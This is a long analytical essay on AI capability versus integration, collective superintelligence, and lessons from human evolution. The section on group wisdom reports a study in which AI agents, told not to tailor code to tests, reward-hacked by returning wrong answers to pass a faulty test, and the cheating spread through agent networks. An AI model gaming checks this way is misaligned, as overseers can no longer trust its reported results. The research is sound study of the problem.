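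*AI as Normal Technology* also makes claims about capability, which need separate testing. It calls superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined", and predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Neither claim follows from slow adoption, but the word "normal" makes it easy to confuse capability with integration. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, asks whether the label fits if the view allows for something like artificial general intelligence within a few decades. It can fit if "normal" describes how a technology spreads, but in that sense the label doesn't imply that AI will never be superhuman.

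### Whether capable AI can speed up its own adoption

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson thought that much of the evidence favored Narayanan and Kapoor. He pointed to average economic growth, US unemployment below 5% and rising employment among radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable to automation. The opposing camp expects, as Good did, that AI will start improving itself. Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark put the chance of this happening by 2028 at 60%. If it did, the history of technologies like electricity might be a poor guide, since electricity did not improve itself.

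*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) challenges the historical comparisons more directly. Narayanan and Kapoor had suggested that people might be adopting generative AI more slowly than they adopted personal computers, after accounting for hours of use and the high price of a PC. The critique argues that better comparisons are smartphones, search engines and social media, which took off in years. It adds that surveys of adults leave out AI use through businesses' own software. It also argues that AI can now do much of the work of turning models into products. By then, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had written about 90% of its own code.

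Capability could plausibly cause integration this way, but the speedup depends on which stage takes the longest. Suppose a bank needs one year to build a screening product, one year to train its staff and three years to obtain approvals, renegotiate contracts and rewrite its procedures. If AI makes the building ten times faster, adoption takes 4.1 years instead of five. Even if building and training took no time, the bank would still need three years. To get below that, AI would have to shorten the approvals, perhaps by preparing the evidence for regulators or persuading managers to take more risks.

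Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that an AI system can't remove bottlenecks outside itself by improving its own design. They also think people should keep many of those limits in place, and they describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction. This weakens it as a forecast, because a government or company that fears falling behind may remove the limits. The critique allows that they "might be completely right about diffusion" and objects mainly to the conclusion that AI is therefore normal. It points out that slow adoption is evidence about institutions rather than the technology they are adopting. An argument for rapid integration needs to identify the slowest step and explain how AI would speed it up.

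### How use feeds back into capability

Integration can also raise capability. Revenue pays for more computing power, as in Altman's flywheel, and use can produce training data and reveal faults worth fixing. If better models then attract more customers, integration and capability reinforce each other.

A feedback loop like this can fade out. Suppose a 10% improvement in capability brings in 5% more revenue, which pays for a further 2% improvement. Each round is a fifth the size of the previous one, so the improvements are 10%, 2%, 0.4% and so on, and add up to about 12.5%, a quarter more than the original gain. For progress to accelerate through this loop alone, each round would have to produce an improvement at least as large as the one before. An argument that relies on the loop therefore needs estimates of how much revenue a capability gain brings in and how much further improvement that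 revenue funds. Lock-in could weaken one of these links, because a supplier whose customers can't leave has less need to improve.

In the short run, using AI more can even slow gains in capability, because serving customers and training new models require the same scarce computers, and revenue takes time to turn into more of them. After Fable 5 came back, Anthropic planned to remove it from subscriptions and charge for it by usage, partly because of concerns about computing capacity. The software developer Simon Willison writes in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026) that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made that plan untenable. From 20 July Anthropic included Fable in its more expensive subscriptions, with limits on use, and Willison wondered whether the company would have to cut back on training.

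### Interpreting the gap

AI solved 98% of a set of physics problems, and 16% of employees use AI every day. Subtracting one figure from the other is meaningless because the first measures capability and the second measures integration. AI's ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show that it already runs the economy, since most companies in McKinsey's survey reported no effect on profit. The small effect on profits is also no reason to dismiss the capability, because several independent programs have checked the proof.

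The gap doesn't show that AI's economic effects will stay small. McKinsey published its survey in August 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the results couldn't reflect any effect of that model. If organizations take five years to adapt, profits in 2026 would mainly reflect what firms could do with the AI of 2021. A fairer comparison would be between today's integration and the models available when firms began to reorganize, though nobody knows exactly how long the lag is.

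Lag is one possible explanation, but the limit may instead be the tasks people give AI. Few businesses need a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and older models may already be good enough for most of the tasks that people hand over, as Hua suspects. Data on individual firms could help separate the two explanations. If lag is the main cause, firms that adopted AI in 2023 should report larger effects than similar firms that adopted the same tools in 2025, and the effects should keep growing even without a new model. If the tasks are the limit, then however long firms have used AI, their profits should stay flat until they find harder work for it.

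## Deciding whether a network can count as a superhuman intelligence

Some writers would reject the distinction between capability and integration. They think that intelligence belongs to groups, and that the expected superhuman intelligence is the network that people and machines form together. On that view, building AI into society is the same as building a superhuman intelligence.

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

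1. Groups can solve problems that none of their members could solve alone.
2. Anything that can solve such problems is a superhuman intelligence.
3. Integrating AI into a society makes its groups better at solving problems.
4. So the integration of AI and the growth of superhuman intelligence are the same thing.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since no single engineer could design an airliner. The second depends on what the label means, and the third is a factual claim that may be true of some groups and not others. Even if all three are true, they show only that integration makes a group more intelligent. The intelligence would also belong to the group as a whole, which may have had it before AI arrived.

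### Networks that "wake up"

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge listed four ways technology might produce an intelligence greater than ours. Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks could "wake up" together with their users. The links between people and computers could become so close that the users counted as superhuman. Or biologists could improve the human intellect directly.

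Vinge thought that the internet, as a combined tool of people and machines, was developing faster than the other projects he listed for amplifying human intelligence, and that it might bring about the Singularity before anything else did. He already saw a "group mind" in Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. He thought the computer systems of 1993 would break down from their own complexity without the help Usenet gave administrators.

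Vinge gave no test for whether a network has "woken up." But the phrase implies that a network can be large and busy without waking up, and he described a future in which people have very powerful hardware and nothing ever does. So he treated integration as a possible cause of superhuman intelligence, which is a weaker claim than saying they are the same thing.

Vinge also distinguished weak superhumanity, a humanlike mind that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, which would be different in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of experience. Similarly, connecting a billion people in a network doesn't obviously produce a thought that is beyond all of them.

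In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and is especially good at tasks they can divide up and do in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't. Bostrom thought that any of the three could eventually build the others. If so, a collective superintelligence made of ordinary minds might one day invent a machine with a better mind than any of them, but that wouldn't make the collective itself a quality superintelligence.

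His bar for the collective form is high. The definition in the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* requires performance that "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. Today's companies and governments presumably count as current cognitive systems, so none of them qualifies.

### The case for a social superintelligence

E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, uses a much lower standard. In a November 2025 talk, reported in Harvard's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that superintelligence is already all around us in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, which have capabilities that individuals lack. One of his examples is Kaizen, a system that Japanese factories introduced after the Second World War. Managers gave workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, and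 the workers became better at improving their own part of it without having to understand everything that goes into a car.

Weyl's idea of intelligence differs from Good's. Weyl cares less about whether a system can complete a task in a humanlike way than about whether it monitors its own functioning and responds to new information by some internal logic. A corporation could meet that standard without outperforming anyone. Weyl can therefore be right that superintelligence, in his sense, has existed for thousands of years, even though Good's ultraintelligent machine does not exist yet.

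The long history also makes his view an awkward basis for claims about AI. If democracies were superintelligent before computers existed, AI didn't make them so. Someone who concludes from Weyl's examples that AI is becoming superintelligent as institutions adopt it attributes the whole institution's abilities to one of its tools. The hold-one-fixed test shows the mistake. If a large bank stopped using AI and hired enough clerks, it could still screen far more payments than any one person.

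Weyl gives a reason to doubt the third premise. He thinks collective intelligence depends on common knowledge, meaning what people know that others know too. Columbia's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here—and It's Social* (2025) says he worries that social platforms erode it. People may be well informed individually but worse at acting together if they badly misjudge how much violence their political opponents would tolerate. In that case, a society has become less intelligent while becoming more connected. Weyl wants online tools that show people where communities agree, as some in Taiwan do. That aim is sensible whether or not democracies count as superintelligences.

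Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that the picture of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is "almost certainly wrong". In their account, earlier intelligence explosions came from new social units of thinking, such as larger primate groups, language, writing and bureaucracy, rather than from better individual brains. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy, and they describe the system as "functionally more intelligent than he was". They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents, some of which will copy themselves, give subtasks to the copies and combine the results.

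Part of their evidence comes from the written reasoning of AI models. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examined how two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, worked through 8,262 problems. The models' reasoning often reads like an argument between several people, which Kim and colleagues call a "society of thought". On a chemistry problem, for example, R1 corrected itself about which molecule was involved, while DeepSeek-V3, a model without the same training in reasoning, went straight on to a wrong answer. After adjusting for length, R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than V3's to contain questions followed by answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift of perspective.

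Kim and colleagues also tested whether the conversation helps. Strengthening a feature linked to expressions of surprise in conversation made a smaller version of R1 more accurate. When they trained small models with rewards only for accuracy and correct formatting, self-questioning appeared in the models' output. Models first trained on dialogues improved faster than models first trained on monologues, especially early on.

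This is good evidence that argument-like reasoning helps a model solve problems, but it does little to show that integration and capability are the same, because the whole "society" exists inside one model. An isolated model with no users could hold such debates with itself and become better at mathematics. If anything, the finding shows how a single system could acquire some of the advantages of a group.

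*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. It describes four routes from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI): more computing power and data, new methods, AI systems that improve AI, and large collectives of AI agents. Such a network of separate systems could be a fully automated corporation, a market in which agents trade services, or many copies of one agent under central direction. An AGI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee, which would remove much of the need for layers of management.

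Genewein and colleagues think the collective route is plausible but its dynamics are poorly understood. Groups of people gain from working in parallel and specializing. Today's AI collectives often gain only from working in parallel, since many consist of the same model with different prompts, and it is unclear how much such similar agents can add to one another's intelligence. Genewein and colleagues also give a reason the next explosion may not resemble earlier ones. Human intelligence grew mostly through culture and cooperation because people couldn't redesign their own brains. Developers can change an AI system's design quickly, so improvements to individual systems may matter much more this time.

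The "network" differs between these accounts. Weyl's consists of people and their institutions, while Evans and colleagues' is a mixture of people and AI agents. Genewein and colleagues' automated corporation could consist entirely of AI. If it became superhuman, that would be a gain in capability, and it could happen before any outside institution relied on the corporation.

### Calculation without a mind

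Markets and bureaucracies don't have minds, but they can do things that no person can. In Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell quotes a 2010 essay by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who describes them as vast information-processing systems that are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence, yet ceaselessly calculating". Shalizi writes of their "drive" to expand, but finds words like "agenda" and "purpose" too anthropomorphic.

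When a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises, and manufacturers on the other side of the world use less of it. They don't need to know about the flood, and no one has to work out who should cut back. Farrell and Shalizi group large language models with markets and bureaucracies because the models condense a huge body of human writing into something people can use, as markets do with information about supply and demand.

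Farrell says that he developed this account with Shalizi, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and James Evans. Evans also expects a social intelligence explosion, so some of the dispute is about what to call the facts. But the choice of words affects which questions people ask. Thinking of a market as a social technology rather than a mind leads people to ask who wrote the rules and who loses by them, instead of what the market wants. Farrell's approach also makes it easier to see that a system can do terrible harm without a mind, as Horizon did to the sub-postmasters.

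### What companies can and can't do

A popular version of the identity argument is that corporations are already superintelligent. Some people infer that superhuman AI would be no more dangerous than a big company, and others that big companies are the real danger. Both inferences depend on how much corporations and superhuman AI have in common.

AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, argues that of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, corporations come closest to the collective form. A company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because it can divide the work into pieces that one person can do. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute or play great chess at one second per move. And ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, although Einstein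 succeeded.

The bank that screens 100,000 payments a day illustrates the limit on speed. If a clerk needs two minutes for each payment, one clerk can screen 240 in eight hours, and 417 clerks can screen them all, which is far beyond any individual. But a customer still waits at least two minutes for a payment, no matter how many clerks the bank hires.

Companies sometimes seem to react quickly because they have done the thinking beforehand. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can try to stop the thief at once, but no faster than anyone else could. Target may have been much smarter than any individual in arranging for that employee to be there, but the planning could have taken months or years.

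The limit on quality is harder to establish. Suppose the scores of individual physicists' best ideas on a problem follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If the physicists think independently, the best idea from a group of ten will score about 115 on average. That average rises to about 125 for 100 physicists, 132 for 1,000 and 139 for 10,000, with each tenfold increase bringing a smaller gain. If general relativity scores 160, a single physicist has about one chance in a billion of reaching it, and all 10,000 together have about one in 100,000. The group would also have to recognize the idea as its best.

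This calculation assumes that the idea has to come from one mind. *Superintelligence* suggests that this might be true of problems with many interdependent parts and no steps that anyone can check separately, possibly including some scientific breakthroughs and some kinds of strategy. Chess partly illustrates this. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, won a hard-fought game against tens of thousands of people who discussed and voted on their moves over the internet. However, a commenter on the AISafety.info article objects that a sufficiently clever organization of ordinary minds might be able to emulate a greater one. The claim about Einstein is a reasonable intuition, but nobody has tested it with ten thousand physicists.

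The corporation argument applies less to networks made entirely of AI. Bostrom thought that better organization would improve humanity's abilities only slowly, because organizations run by people have to work on human timescales. AI agents don't have that constraint. Developers can copy an agent with everything it has learned, run it faster and give it direct access to what the other copies know. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has already helped translate Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. So we can't conclude from the limits and safety record of companies that a network of AI agents would be just as limited or safe.

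### When a group is wiser than its members

Adding members or connections doesn't by itself make a group more intelligent, but adding members can make its decisions more accurate when they err independently. Suppose 101 judges vote on whether a payment is fraudulent, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The number who are right averages 60.6, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. A majority needs only 51, roughly two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

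Now suppose that half the time all of them copy one judge. In those cases the group is no better than that judge and is right 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is:

½ × 98% + ½ × 60% = 79%

Adding a million more judges would hardly help, because even if the group were always right when its members thought for themselves, its accuracy would rise only to 80%. An expert who is right 85% of the time would be less accurate than the independent judges but more accurate than the ones who copy. Voting can also amplify error. If each independent judge were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right in 2% of cases.

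AI agents can save effort and pick up better methods by looking at one another's work, but they can also pick up worse ones. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents working on programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Some cheated anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test. This is a form of "reward hacking", which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

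Agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave only limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

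Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see what six neighbors had submitted in the previous round, without labels showing which submissions had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating among the rest rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, the cheating rate was 44% where at least one neighbor had cheated and 2% where none had.

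That last comparison alone could mislead, since a problem that tempts one agent to cheat may also tempt its neighbors. But agents also copied cheating in other experiments, where Vaid controlled what they saw. Team size alone made little difference. When the shared record was empty, only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated.

The experiments cover only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the experiments that included it, even after seeing an accepted cheat. So we can't infer how often cheating spreads among agents working in companies. The results do show that the errors of connected agents can be far from independent, and that anyone who counts 256 agreeing agents as 256 separate opinions may be badly overconfident.

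Good information also spread. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12% instead of 30%. The model and its instructions were the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the agents told one another. This is a serious problem for the identity claim, because the amount of connection can't be the same thing as the network's intelligence if connecting the same agents can make their joint work better or worse depending on how they are connected.

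### Five tests for the label

A network could still be a superhuman intelligence. The definition of superhuman general intelligence refers to a single AI system, but a single system can have many parts. Genewein and colleagues allow for an ASI that consists of millions of instances working in parallel. Five tests help decide whether a network qualifies, and the example of a large bank staffed only by people shows how they work.

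| Test | What to ask | The bank |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of tasks | Does it outperform the best people at nearly everything? | No, mainly at work it can divide up |
| Quality of the best output | Can it produce ideas that no person could? | Large projects, yes; single insights, rarely |
| Speed | Does it respond to new problems faster than a person? | Usually slower |
| Unity of goals | Do its parts work toward the same ends? | Partly, since staff have their own interests |
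| Doing without people | Would it keep working if the people left? | No |

Breadth and quality need a standard of comparison. Genewein and colleagues say that an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and perhaps work ten times faster. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010, because otherwise the experts could meet any standard by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. This standard is much higher than beating the best individual, and it stops a company from qualifying merely because it employs many people.

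Unity of goals matters because a network whose parts have different goals may have great abilities that nobody can direct at one problem. A bank's traders, lawyers and shareholders, for example, want different things. *Superintelligence* suggests that a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid this trouble. But even such a group may not always avoid it, since in Vaid's results some agents kept a rule and others broke it, though all ran the same model under the same rule. Unity also doesn't imply good judgment. Bostrom imagines a very well coordinated organization that can run most businesses and invent most technologies, but doesn't take proper precautions against its own destruction.

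The last test most clearly separates Weyl's examples from the machine Good imagined. A democracy can't exist without people, though an automated corporation might keep operating. Genewein and colleagues consider a precise version of the test, though they don't adopt it as their definition. It compares the system working alone with the same system assisted by a large group of people. If the two perform equally well, the people add nothing to the system's intelligence.

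Suppose the bank's AI catches 90% of fraud alone, the clerks catch 80% alone, and together they catch 97%. The combination does better than either, so it has some collective intelligence, but without the clerks the catch rate would fall to 90%. If the AI caught 97% alone, the bank would catch just as much fraud without the clerks. That ability would still be narrow, and it would come from the AI's capability rather than from how thoroughly the bank had integrated it.

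People who are indispensable to a network have some power over it, at least if they can act together. Clerks can refuse to approve a payment, and voters can change a government. They would not have this power over a network that could do everything without them.

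## Weighing the argument from human evolution

Humans came to dominate the planet quickly by evolutionary standards, and writers on AI often use that history to predict what AI will do. One common argument is that humans succeeded by sharing what they learned, rather than through exceptional individual brains, so AI's leap will also come from networks. Evans and colleagues reason in much this way when they predict a social intelligence explosion. The argument has five steps:

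1. On their own, people are not much cleverer than other apes.
2. People are far better at learning from one another, so their knowledge accumulates over generations.
3. Larger and better-connected populations accumulate more of it.
4. This accumulation, rather than individual brainpower, explains human dominance.
5. AI resembles humanity in the relevant ways, so its leap will come from networks too.

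The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is the best-known defender of the view of human history behind this argument. He calls a population that shares knowledge a "collective brain". Henrich (2016) imagines parachuting you and your colleagues into a remote African forest with a troop of capuchin monkeys and no equipment, then counting the survivors after a year. More of the monkeys would probably survive. People do live in such forests, but they rely on techniques for finding food and making shelter that no single person invented.

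### Children and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were still years from starting school. They should have outperformed the apes by a similar margin on every task if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly on the social tasks if humans have a special talent for learning from others.

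| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Using noise to find a hidden reward | 85% | 61% | 56% |

The averages fit the idea of a special social talent, but the noise task complicates that explanation. Children also beat the apes at two other tasks that required them to work out a cause before touching anything. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctively human skill might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. If so, the difference between children and apes would be one of individual reasoning.

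The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them. The study therefore shows only that toddlers are no better than chimpanzees at physical problems, which is weaker than the argument's first step. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills, but testing this would be unethical.

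### How a population can lose its skills

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modeled how a population could lose skills without anyone becoming less intelligent. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners do better through luck or insight, and a larger population is likely to contain more of them. Average skill changes in each generation by:

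β(0.577 + ln N) − α

Here N is the number of people, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, β is how much the copies vary, and 0.577 is a mathematical constant. If α is 4 points and β is 1, a population of 10 loses about 1.1 points per generation, while a population of 100 gains about 1.2. The break-even size is 31. Easier skills have a lower α, so a smaller population can keep them.

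Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. He argues that over roughly 8,000 years, Tasmanians lost a series of valuable technologies, probably including bone tools and cold-weather clothing, because too few people remained in contact to sustain the harder skills. If he is right, this is close to a natural experiment in which people's brains stayed the same while the network of people they could learn from shrank.

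But Tasmania is a single case, and its people may have stopped making some tools because they no longer needed them. According to the rival risk hypothesis, people make more specialized tools where their food supply is less reliable. Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, reply that the two hypotheses explain different things. Risk gives people a reason to make complex tools, and population size limits how complex those tools can become. This is reasonable, but it makes the population hypothesis harder to test, because a large society with simple tools would no longer be evidence against it.

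Comparisons of many societies have given mixed results. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution*, found that among 40 nonindustrial farming and herding groups, larger populations had more tools and more complex ones, even after accounting for risk. But Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, say the evidence counts against the hypothesis for societies that don't produce food, which would include the Tasmanians, who were hunter-gatherers. Defenders of the hypothesis answer that studies finding no effect often treat neighboring groups as isolated. A band of 50 people that regularly meets ten other bands can learn from far more than 50 people.

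### Group size in the laboratory

In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the effect of group size by giving the same task to 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, each student watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then drew these tools in 15 rounds of a computer game. After each round, players saw their teammates' designs and scores. Most began with tools worse than those in the video, but groups of 8 and 16 ended with tools at least as good. Those two sizes did about equally well, so the benefit of larger groups may level off.

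Andersson and Read reanalyzed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse. The dispute is about the net, the harder tool to make. *Derex et al. reply* (2014) estimated that a lone player would have a 20% chance of still making nets in the last round. If players were independent, the chance that at least one member of a group was still making them would be 36% in a pair, 59% in a group of four, 83% in a group of eight and 97% in a group of 16. Larger groups can therefore preserve a difficult skill even if being in one makes nobody better at it. Individuals in larger groups did make nets more often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (P = 0.11). The experiment is therefore better evidence that larger groups preserve skills than that they make their members more skilled.

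*United We Improve* (Yong, 2013) quotes Henrich, who led a similar study, as saying that for producing complex tools "it's better to be social than smart". An experiment whose players are all students can't show that, because it varies how social the players are but not how smart.

### Dividing the credit

Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, varied both. Their players had 45 minutes to combine simple items into tools and use the tools to build totem poles. Some players were students, and others were bots that tried combinations at random. Players worked alone or in groups of six, whose members could see what the others had discovered and how to make it.

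| Average score | Alone | In a group of six |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | 51 | 99 |
| Students | 181 | 1,461 |

Sharing roughly doubled the bots' scores and multiplied the students' by eight. The groups had six times as much labor, but that doesn't explain the students' gain, because even the best of 60 lone students scored only 1,250. Lone students also beat the groups of bots, so in this game intelligence helped more than sharing, and having both helped much more than having either alone.

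How much of the 1,410-point difference between lone bots and grouped students we attribute to sharing depends on which change we make first. If we first put the bots into groups, their score rises by 48 points, and replacing them with students adds 1,362, so sharing accounts for 3% of the difference. If we first replace the bots with students, the score rises by 130, and grouping the students adds 1,280, so sharing accounts for 91%. Both calculations are correct. We can measure what a network adds for a particular kind of mind, or what a better mind adds within a particular network, but there is no single answer to how much each contributed overall. The "rather than" in the fourth step of the argument assumes that such an answer exists.

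The "isolated" students had spent about nineteen years absorbing language and other people's knowledge before they sat down alone. The bots were also much less capable than any ape, and Derex and Boyd think the game probably suited people's intuitions about physical objects. The effects of brains and culture are even harder to separate in human history. Over evolutionary time, better brains would have allowed people to accumulate more culture, which would in turn have made better brains more useful. The ability to learn from others is also a capability of the individual brain, even though it is useless without anyone to learn from.

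### Hanson and Yudkowsky on why chimpanzees fell behind

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog whether a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Both appealed to human origins. Hanson thought the key difference between humans and chimpanzees was that humans could save and accumulate knowledge that used to be lost when its owner died. Yudkowsky emphasized the change in brains that made this possible.

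Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is an imaginary conversation set before humans had built anything impressive. A believer in brains predicts that humans will build on each other's ideas without chimpanzees, because explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than anything it could offer in return would be worth. A skeptic objects that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with humans, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The believer replies that a small increase in a brain's complexity might suddenly make it much more capable, but admits that the reasons are hard to work out. Elsewhere in the debate, Yudkowsky pointed out that a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees don't equal one human. He guessed that one improvement had led to another in human evolution. Understanding others might have led to understanding oneself,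 then to language and politics, which rewarded people for outwitting each other.

An even older precedent was the first molecule to copy itself. Yudkowsky observes in *The First World Takeover* that it had no partners to share improvements with, and all life descends from it.

Hanson agreed that early humans' brain innovations couldn't spread to chimpanzees, since genes rarely cross between species. But people can imitate one another, so later innovators gained less of an advantage. When farming spread through Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers seem to have supplied only 20% to 50% of the later population, because locals learned to farm too. Western Europeans made up about 18% of the world's population in 1500, and Hanson doubted that more than half of people today descend from them. If he was right, the Industrial Revolution increased their share less than threefold. He expected AI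 innovations to leak in a similar way.

The two therefore disagreed less about human evolution than about how easily improvements in AI would spread. Yudkowsky thought that people couldn't install an AI's better thinking methods in their own brains, and that even two AI systems would struggle to exchange what they had learned if their designs differed. Language models have made exchange between AI systems easier than he expected. Models with different designs can read each other's text, and developers can train one on another's output. A secret improvement to a model's design or training is harder to copy, and people still can't install it in their brains. So recent experience supports Hanson on the spread of knowledge between AI systems, and Yudkowsky on the barrier between those systems and human brains.

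Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, questions whether AI could leave people as far behind as people left chimpanzees. He regards the emergence of conceptual understanding as a step from having none to having some. If people have already taken that step, they should be able to grasp in general terms what a superhuman AI is doing. But they might still have nothing to trade with it, and Yudkowsky's point about chimpanzees depended on trade as well as comprehension.

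### Christiano on what evolution was selecting for

The AI researcher Paul Christiano offered another explanation in 2018. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020) quotes it and calls it the "changing selection pressures argument". He argued that evolution wasn't mainly selecting chimpanzees for using technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so we shouldn't be surprised if simple changes would have made them much better at these things. Once such abilities began to matter for survival, evolution could make those changes quickly.

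Suppose a supplier spends ten years making a bank's fraud software cheaper to run. Accuracy rises only from 60% to 62% because nobody is working on it. Then the bank starts paying for accuracy, and the supplier makes all the easy improvements it had ignored, raising accuracy to 85% within a year. If the supplier had worked on accuracy from the beginning, it would have made those improvements one at a time.

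Christiano concludes that AI should improve more smoothly than human abilities did, because developers already want AI to be good at things like science. A reply in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* accepts that such changes to chimpanzees probably existed and asks whether AI developers would overlook similar ones. They may sometimes do so. For years developers trained language models mainly to predict text, and only later began to reward them heavily for reaching correct answers, as DeepSeek did with R1. This changed what developers were selecting for, but its effect was much smaller than the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

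Christiano's argument suggests that the human leap could have been fast whether brains or networks were responsible, so the leap's speed is poor evidence about what will drive progress in AI.

### Whether AI faces the same limits

People need one another's knowledge partly because brains are small, lives are short and teaching is slow and unreliable. Some of these limits are much weaker for AI. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues against using human evolution to predict a sudden jump in AI capabilities. In most species, an animal passes on its genes but not what it has learned. Humans found a way to pass on much more, but AI developers don't have to wait for a similar breakthrough because they can already keep what a model learns in training.

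Developers can also copy an AI model exactly. In Henrich's model, perfect copying means that α and β are both zero, so average skill stays the same whether there are ten copies or ten million. AI therefore doesn't need a large population to preserve its skills. But perfect copying produces no improvements either, so those have to come from further training, experiments or agents that try different things.

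A model can also absorb far more culture than any person. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.6 billion words in 60 years. A model trained on ten trillion words takes in as much text as about 3,800 such readers. It doesn't remember or understand all of that text, but it can combine knowledge from more fields than any one person could master. Evans and colleagues see language models as humanity's accumulated culture put to work in a computer. That is a good description, but it weakens the argument from human history to AI networks, because a single model can now hold much of what the human network produced.

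Networks could still help AI in other ways. Much practical knowledge isn't in writing, and texts often report what worked without explaining how to do it. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, students who could see what their teammates had made, but not how, averaged 654 points, compared with 1,461 for those who could see how. An AI system that has only read about a factory may need the factory's workers to fill in similar gaps. Hanson argued that most useful tools require thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. A very capable AI might find many of these by itself but would still have to test some in the world.

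However, sharing everything can be a disadvantage. Derex and Mesoudi describe models and experiments in which close contact makes people settle on the same solutions and leaves them fewer ideas to combine. Derex and Boyd found that groups of six students split into three loosely connected pairs averaged 1,275 points, not far below the fully connected groups, and all of them built a totem pole, compared with 87% in the fully connected groups. A million identical copies that instantly share every discovery might explore less than a smaller number of different models. Copies also don't share discoveries automatically. A model doesn't usually retain what it learns in a conversation, so developers have to pass lessons on through shared records or further training.

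Even if AI's leap comes from a network, the network could consist entirely of AI agents, like Genewein and colleagues' automated corporation, so the leap wouldn't have to involve integration into society.

### What each reading has to assume

Henrich's evidence and Yudkowsky's argument are compatible. A change in brains could have made cumulative culture possible, and culture could have produced most of what people have built since. Their readings of that history suggest different futures for AI because each of them expects a different part of that history to repeat.

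| Reading | Assumption about humans | Assumption about AI |
|---|---|---|
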